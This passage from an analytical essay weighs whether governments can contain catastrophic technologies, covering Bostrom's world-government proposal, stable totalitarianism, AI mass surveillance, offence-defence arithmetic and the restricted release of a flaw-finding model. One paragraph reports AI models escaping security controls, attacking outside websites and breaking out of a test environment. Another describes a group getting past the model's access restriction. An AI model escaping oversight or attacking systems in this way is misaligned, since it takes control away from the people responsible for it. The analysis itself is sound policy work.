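Perfect control at home does not stop a laboratory in another country from making a germ that could kill billions, so Bostrom thinks every state would need adequate controls against such a germ. Some dangers also come from states themselves. If a new weapon gave a decisive advantage to whoever struck first, each government would have a reason to strike before its rivals did, however well it supervised its own citizens. Bostrom adds that strong domestic control may have made past wars worse, because it helped states tax, conscript and spread propaganda.

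Bostrom's answer is effective global governance, meaning an arrangement that can reliably make states cooperate when civilisation is at stake. It could be an institution with powers of inspection, or even a single dominant superpower, and it could forbid every state to use the weapon. He accepts that this would be dangerous. If a world government fell to a bad ideology, no rival would be left to show that life could be better, and political progress might end for good.

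Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and technological progress, doubts that such a government would reduce the risk of devastation, even if that were all we cared about. States have committed many of the worst massacres in history, several of them within their own borders, such as the Khmer Rouge's in Cambodia. A world state would need to crush dissent to survive. It would also want nuclear weapons and powerful AI to keep its subjects in check, so it would pursue the technologies it was supposed to suppress.

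Tabarrok also argues that a government with the power to solve a problem won't necessarily solve it. Most countries subsidise farming or fossil fuels despite the damage, because the people who benefit are organised and everyone else hardly notices the cost. He expects a world government to be more vulnerable to such groups, since it could spread the cost over billions of people. If it banned the wrong technologies, there would be no other country where someone could develop a remedy.

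These objections are stronger against a world state with unlimited powers than against narrower arrangements. Tabarrok accepts that agreements and monitoring have restrained nuclear weapons. His historical examples don't quite settle the matter, since he concedes that none of those massacres killed 15 per cent of the world's population, and a germ of the kind Bostrom describes might. Bostrom claims only that vulnerability to such technologies is one reason in favour of a world government, and he doesn't recommend one all things considered. But Tabarrok identifies a real gap, because Bostrom explains what an effective government could do and says much less about why a world government would do it.

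Democracies have the same trouble with borders. They may find allies more easily, as CoCom's members did, but their treaties also fail if they leave out one capable country.

### The case that total power could last

The weaknesses described so far come mostly from a period when rulers had to govern through other people. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers with a large social impact, considers what might happen if rulers no longer had to. It names three forces that have brought down totalitarian regimes: foreign enemies, resistance at home, and the death or replacement of the leader. Foreign armies defeated Nazi Germany and the Khmer Rouge, and the Soviet Union collapsed within a few years of Gorbachev taking over.

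Advanced AI might counter all three. A state far ahead of its rivals could conquer or intimidate them, then watch for anyone catching up. Machines could detect resistance before it grew, and autonomous weapons would fire on a crowd when soldiers might refuse. A dictator could leave an AI in charge with instructions to pursue the same goals indefinitely, using many copies and error-correcting software to keep its code from changing.

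80,000 Hours thinks this is unlikely. It puts the chance that technology makes such rule possible in roughly the next century at 25 per cent, the chance that someone then tries at 25 per cent, and the chance that they succeed at 5 per cent. Multiplying these gives about 0.3 per cent. It is pretty uncertain about all three figures. If the last were 50 per cent, the risk would be about 3 per cent.

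Bryan Caplan, an economist quoted by 80,000 Hours, gives a higher estimate over a longer period, a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. If the number of countries doesn't fall, his estimate drops to 0.1 per cent. If it falls to one, his estimate rises to 25 per cent. Caplan says these are guesses, but they are a serious problem for Bostrom's proposal, because on his numbers a single world government would make lasting tyranny 250 times as likely as if the number of countries didn't fall. He particularly worries that fear of pandemics or AI will persuade governments to build surveillance systems that a tyrant could later take over.

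### How much AI changes

The Stasi had about 91,000 staff and 189,000 informers in 1989, or roughly one for every 60 East Germans. China would need about 24 million people to match that. AI could do much of the listening instead. If a person speaks 16,000 words a day, that is about 21,000 tokens, the pieces into which language models divide text. In 2025, some small models cost about ten cents per million tokens of input. At that price, processing everything a person says would cost less than a dollar a year, or just over $1 billion a year for all of China. Microphones and transcription would cost extra, and the model would make mistakes, but the state would no longer need an informer in every block of flats.

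Some governments appear to be moving this way. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked set of 133,000 examples that someone in China had assembled to train a language model to flag sensitive posts, including complaints about corrupt police and rural poverty. Such a model can detect veiled criticism that a list of banned words would miss. That October OpenAI said it had banned users with apparent links to Chinese government bodies, one of whom had asked ChatGPT to help plan a system for tracking the travel of Uyghurs and other "high-risk" people.

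Neither case shows how many staff a working system would save, or even that the systems were used. The training examples were found because somebody had left them in a database without a password, much like the Shanghai police records. In February 2026 OpenAI described a campaign to intimidate Chinese dissidents abroad, which it had discovered because a participant kept notes on it in ChatGPT. The campaign seemed to involve hundreds of human operators. AI had made them more productive, but using it had also created a new way for information about their work to leak.

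AI seems more likely to remove the state's dependence on large numbers of loyal staff than any other weakness considered here. If AI cut the Panopticon's nine million officers to 9,000, the expected number of leaks in the earlier example would fall from 90 a year to one every eleven years. But each remaining officer would probably have access to far more data, so one leak could do more damage. Anyone who stole the AI's weights could also practise evading it in private.

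Machines would also bring a loyalty problem. Ding and Anderson recall that models from Anthropic and OpenAI eluded security controls in 2026 and attacked other organisations' websites, and that Kimi K3 broke out of a British government test environment. A dictator who replaces his generals with an AI no longer has to fear that they will stage a coup, but he has to trust that the AI will do what he meant. Error-correcting software can keep its code the same for a thousand years, including any goals that were wrong to begin with.

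AI could partly remedy the ruler's ignorance, because a system that reads sensors and laboratory records directly doesn't depend on frightened officials to pass on the news. It is less likely to solve Wintrobe's problem of knowing who is loyal, since people who know they are being monitored will watch what they say. If the system is trained on citizens who are pretending to be loyal, it will learn to recognise convincing pretence. It might do better with signs that people can't easily fake, but it isn't clear that anyone has found reliable ones.

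AI might also weaken a government's economic dependence on skilled workers. A government that could replace most of its scientists and programmers with AI would need to exempt fewer people from its controls, and could close more of its network with less harm to its economy. It would then depend on chips and data centres instead, and even China currently struggles to get enough of the best chips.

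AI does little to reduce the danger that the state itself poses, and may well increase it. A government that builds AI for surveillance and cyberattack has created something that can escape or leak, as anthrax and EternalBlue did. AI also does not remove the resentment that repression causes, although it may help the state catch people who act on it. Borders would stop mattering only if one state's AI let it dominate all the others, and every rival would have a strong reason to prevent that.

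Even a regime that lasted for centuries might not be good at containment. North Korea's ruling family has held power since the 1940s but has not kept out South Korean soap operas. A regime can stay in power by defeating only the movements large enough to threaten it, but to contain a germ that could kill billions, it has to stop every individual who tries to release one, including its own scientists.

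## What delay and defence can achieve

According to premise 5, one successful attack, or a few, is enough for disaster. If that is right, a state has to stop every attacker, which even Bostrom's Panopticon might not manage. But the harm an attack does also depends on how well its victims can resist it and recover. If h is the harm from each successful attack, the expected harm is

N × p × (1 − s) × h

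A government that can't bring N, p or 1 − s down to zero may still be able to make h small. How small h can be depends on the weapon and on what defenders have prepared.

### Why software is easier to defend than people

The *offence-defence balance* compares the resources needed for a successful attack with those needed to prevent it or limit the damage. A new tool can shift the balance towards attack or defence, and many tools help both sides. An AI model that finds flaws in software is as useful to programmers trying to fix them as to thieves trying to exploit them.

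Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who study the governance of AI, argued in 2019 that the effect of such tools can reverse as both sides use them more. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. Attackers find each one with probability a, and defenders find and fix each one with probability d. If the two sides search independently, the number of flaws that attackers can use is

100 × a × (1 − d)

If a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find 10 per cent of them independently, attackers can use nine on average, because defenders will have fixed one of the ten they find. If better tools raise both rates to 50 per cent, attackers can use 25. At 90 per cent the number falls to nine, and at 99 per cent to about one. Defenders do much better with a head start. If they reach 90 per cent while attackers are still at 10, attackers can use only one flaw.

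Defenders do better still if both sides tend to find the same flaws, and there is some sign that they do. The team behind OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, has several times seen AI tools find a bug that another researcher later found independently, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026).

Defence is much harder against germs than against cyberattacks. Once a programmer has written a software patch, anyone can copy it for free, so premise 1 favours the defenders. A vaccine maker has to test its product on people for months, then manufacture and deliver every dose, while the germ replicates on its own. Deaths are also irreversible, whereas a company can restore a wiped computer from a backup.

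### Kurzweil's computer viruses

In 2000, Kurzweil took some comfort from the history of computer viruses, which replicate as Joy feared new germs and machines would. He wrote that an "immune system" had evolved against them and had been largely effective, despite early fears that they would destroy computer networks. He put the damage at much less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the benefit of computers and communication links, but gave no calculation.

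Recent losses look larger than that. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) suggests that cybercrime might cost around $500 billion a year, though it says the total is hard to estimate. That is about 0.4 per cent of world output. Such losses would be less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the benefit of computers only if computers were worth more than $500 trillion a year, about four times world output.

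This isn't quite a fair test, because much cybercrime is fraud or extortion that involves no self-replicating program. WannaCry and NotPetya did replicate, and by the higher estimates they cost about $18 billion together in 2017. For Kurzweil's ratio to hold, the benefits would have to exceed $18 trillion, a little over a fifth of that year's world output, which is high but not absurd. He was probably too optimistic about computer crime as a whole. Still, the losses have stayed small compared with the gains, and the networks have survived.

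Kurzweil's comparison is weaker when he extends it to germs. He conceded that computer viruses are rarely lethal, but thought this strengthened his case. He argued that people write more viruses because the viruses do little harm, and that defenders are fairly relaxed about them. He wrote that "our response on all levels will be vastly more intense" against something that could kill on a large scale.

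Despite an intense response to Covid-19, a fully tested vaccine took eleven months to reach the public. Kurzweil also overlooked that defenders against harmless viruses could learn from thousands of minor failures. Nobody could improve a defence against deadly germs this way if each failure killed a million people.

The idea of an immune system has returned with AI. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) proposes models that learn what normal activity looks like and react to anything unusual before people notice it. Malicious DNA designs are one pattern it mentions that the models could learn. Such a model might stop a suspicious order at a DNA company, but it couldn't undo the release of a pathogen.

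### Buying time and using it

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, accepts most of the argument that containment is impossible. She agrees that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier and that somebody would try them, but she rejects the conclusion that governments must indefinitely stop dangerous models from spreading.

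She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch a few large plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Control would become more intrusive and less effective every year, and she thinks the same would happen with AI. Control takes great effort even when there is a real bottleneck. Nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, according to an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

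Toner would rather use what she calls an *adaptation buffer*, the period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do but attackers can't yet do it. Governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of open models, which postpones its end, or by forecasting well, which brings its start forward, possibly to before the capability exists. When Toner wrote, she thought the buffer had already begun for AI that helps beginners make known germs.

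Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, set out what people could do with the time. They borrow a distinction from climate policy, where cutting emissions is one task and building sea walls is another. Their version of a sea wall is anything that reduces the harm from an AI capability without changing who has it. For a terrorist cyberattack on a power grid, there are three places to intervene:

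- **Avoidance** makes the attempt harder or riskier, for example through agreements between countries to prosecute attackers.
- **Defence** makes the attempt less likely to succeed, for example by sharing information about threats.
- **Remedy** limits the damage afterwards, for example with spare equipment and plans for rapid repair.

These roughly correspond to lowering p, raising s and lowering h in the formula. Bernardi and colleagues don't claim that any particular measure would work, so their framework is more a guide to where to look for measures than evidence that society can adapt in time.

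Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is more hopeful about technology. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he proposed *defensive acceleration*, or speeding up inventions that protect people more than they help attackers. He prefers those that don't require an authority to decide who is dangerous. Clean indoor air, for example, would slow the spread of both natural and man-made viruses without requiring anyone to wear a camera.

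Buterin also sees a use for delay. In 2025 he suggested that, as a last resort, governments should be able to cut the world's AI computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two to give people time to prepare. His approach is hard to apply to tools such as flaw-finding AI, which can be used for both defence and attack. The most anyone can do is give such tools to defenders first.

### How long people stay exposed

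The value of a delay depends on how much time defenders need. If they need D days and have a lead time of L days, then

exposure = D − L, or zero if that is negative

Extra lead time can therefore help a great deal or not at all. If defenders need 100 days, increasing their notice from 50 days to 100 removes the exposure, but increasing it from 100 to 150 gains nothing. If they spend the first 50 days in meetings, those days don't count towards L.

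The time a software flaw leaves organisations exposed can be estimated by counting from the day the flaw becomes public. The rating company Moody's found that organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to exploit (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). The security company Rapid7 found an average of three days between disclosure and exploitation for the serious flaws it tracked (Help Net Security, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Subtracting the second figure from the first gives 87 − 3 = 84 days of exposure between exploitation and patching.

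It varies a lot between machines. The next table uses Microsoft's figures for patching times, from Cybernews' *Attackers exploit just 0.5% of disclosed vulnerabilities*, and assumes the same three-day lead.

| System | Time to patch | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Windows workstations | about 2 weeks | about 11 days |
| Windows servers | over a month | about 4 weeks or more |
| Linux servers and macOS applications | can exceed 10 weeks | can exceed 9 weeks |
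| Network appliances, such as firewalls | can exceed a year | about a year or more |

These results depend heavily on which attackers we count. Cybernews also quotes the security company VulnCheck, which found a median of 80 days from disclosure to exploitation. With that lead time, the 84 days would shrink to seven. But VulnCheck found that attackers exploited almost a quarter of the flaws it studied within 24 hours, and an owner can't know in advance which flaws those will be.

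Sometimes the lead time disappears. In October 2026, details of two critical flaws in PHP, a language that runs millions of websites, leaked before the developers' planned announcement. An exploit appeared online and the developers rushed out emergency patches. Financial Express' *PHP flaw exposes shrinking window to patch software* reports an expert estimate that widespread attacks could begin within 15 minutes of an update's release.

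A computer can be exposed without being damaged. Microsoft links only about 2,000 of the nearly 383,000 flaws disclosed since 1999 to real attacks. Premise 5 is false for most software flaws, though it could hold for a flaw in a system that controls a power station.

Covid-19 gives a biological example. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 10 January 2020, and Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on a vaccine design three days later. The first person to get a fully tested vaccine outside a trial received it on 8 December, 333 days after the sequence was published. By Our World in Data's count, half the world's population had received a first dose by about November 2021, 22 months after the sequence was published. In low-income countries, fewer than one person in 20 had received one by then.

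Defenders had no useful lead time, so the luckiest people were exposed for 333 days and half of humanity for at least 22 months. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused 14.9 million deaths in 2020 and 2021. That is about 0.2 per cent of the world's population, and Bostrom's threshold is roughly eighty times higher. A single release would reach that threshold only if the germ were far deadlier than Covid-19 or defenders were much worse prepared.

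A few months' warning would help less here than with software. If defenders knew exactly which germ was coming, four months' notice would cut the 333 days to about 213. But they would probably know only that people would soon be able to make dangerous germs, and they can't vaccinate everyone against all of them. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations wants to have vaccines ready for initial authorisation within 100 days of identifying a threat, but manufacturers would still have to make billions of doses.

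Measures that slow any germ can fill some of the gap. An outbreak that started with one case and doubled every three days would in theory infect everyone on Earth within the 100 days. If masks, filtered air and distancing stretched the doubling time to ten days, there would be about 1,000 cases in that time. Defenders could also stockpile protective equipment and improve disease monitoring before they know what they are facing. Toner mentions both as examples of what preparation might involve, not as recommendations, and says she is no expert in biosecurity.

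### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In 2026 two AI companies tried to give defenders a head start. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious software flaws, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, for 27 years. Anthropic withheld the model from the public but gave access to launch partners that included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It also promised them up to $100 million worth of free use.

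OpenAI took a similar approach in September with GPT-6 Astra. It limited access to the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

Anthropic's programme produced results quickly. By 22 May, the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in June the company invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries to join, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

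A small group on the chat service Discord got around the restriction on the first day. They guessed the model's web address and got in with the help of a member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported two weeks later that the group still had access but had not used it for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the intrusion had affected its systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. The group had used the model without copying its weights, so Anthropic could in principle shut the group out. But people with worse intentions might have used the same route.

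Within months, other companies came close to matching Mythos Preview on some hacking tests. Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. That summer, the open model Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack in one of its ten attempts. In August, another open model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits in Anthropic's tests, but it was further behind on broader measures of hacking ability. Anthropic had predicted in June that many rivals would have comparable models in 6 to 12 months.

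We can apply the exposure measure with a lead time of four months, or about 120 days. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Adding Moody's 87 days for organisations to install a patch gives 101 days. A flaw that Mythos Preview found on its first day would therefore leave a typical organisation no exposure. One that it found 60 days later would leave 60 + 101 − 120 = 41 days. These figures understate the exposure, because open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse, had by then patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

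### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

The low number of fixes has become the main criticism of the programme. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 reported findings in open-source software by 2 November, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed. Nearly 12,000 of the findings but only 15 of the fixes had been added since early September.

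Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports 5,276 findings that Anthropic had listed publicly and not withdrawn or marked as duplicates. The 217 fixes are about 4 per cent of those. This is a fairer measure than a share of all 37,966 findings, many of which are only suspected flaws. Poireault also describes the burden on the volunteers who have to check the reports. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had assessed, 19 weren't security flaws and six were minor.

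Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, objects that VulnCheck's count leaves out the flaws that companies such as Microsoft find and quietly patch in their own products. Anthropic's survey of its partners covers some of those flaws. The partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. But Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that only 33 organisations supplied data. It also reports that more than 9,300 patches have been released so far for about 135,000 flaws, including those Anthropic found itself. That is about 7 patches for every 100 flaws, though one patch can fix several flaws.

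The calculation that favoured defenders no longer does so if they repair few of the flaws they find. If both sides find 90 per cent of a program's 100 flaws, but defenders fix only 7 per cent of what they find, attackers can use 84 flaws. They could use only nine if defenders fixed everything they found. OpenAI met the same problem in October when it used an unreleased hacking model to attack Linux. Another edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the model produced 948 working ways for an ordinary user to take full control of a machine, for about $1.2 million. During the ten-day run, other contributors patched just over 100 flaws of that kind.

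Repairs are speeding up. Microsoft issued more than 5,100 security fixes between January and mid-November, or nearly 500 a month, compared with around 100 a month in 2025. By the end of November, Anthropic had confirmed patches for 629 of 5,087 flaws in open-source software, or about 12 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). From January 2027, Anthropic plans to allow 30 days before disclosing serious flaws, instead of the usual 90. The shorter deadline may make developers write patches faster, but if they can't keep up, attackers will learn of some flaws before a fix exists.

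### Defenders left outside

Restricted access also favours companies that are already powerful. Anthropic chose its launch partners, and several are among the richest companies in the world. Anthropic and the American government now jointly vet applicants for the programme's least restricted tier. The futurist Jamais Cascio made this objection in *Open the Future* (2004), long before such a model existed. Cascio, who had debated Joy in 2000, warned against leaving dangerous technologies to a "power elite". He expected people who wanted to do harm to get these technologies anyway, and thought openness would at least give millions of others the knowledge to help with the defence.

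For software, Cascio has a point. Anthropic had about 200 partners after the June expansion, but said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. According to Tech Brew (2026), the Discord group had access before even CISA, America's cybersecurity agency. But Stenberg's experience suggests that more people looking for flaws won't help much unless more people also check and fix them. By contrast, sharing the recipe for a germ with a million more people couldn't shorten a clinical trial by much, and one of them might use it to make the germ.

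People outside the group benefit when Microsoft or Apple fixes a product they use, if they install the update. If they don't, the fix may make them less safe, because attackers can study it to find the flaw, as Epoch AI did with Firefox's fixes. A hospital with an old firewall and nobody to update it could be worse off than if no one had found the flaw.

Attackers don't seem to have made much use of the new tools so far. Rapid7 said that a surge in exploitation driven by AI "hasn't materialized", and only 8 per cent of the threat reports it tracked between July and September described attackers using AI in their operations. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited just two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic. Defenders may have used their head start to fix the flaws most useful to attackers. Criminals may also be slow to change their methods, or most of the flaws may never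 have been much use to them. Rapid7's figures end only weeks after the release of GLM-5.3, so it is too soon to tell.
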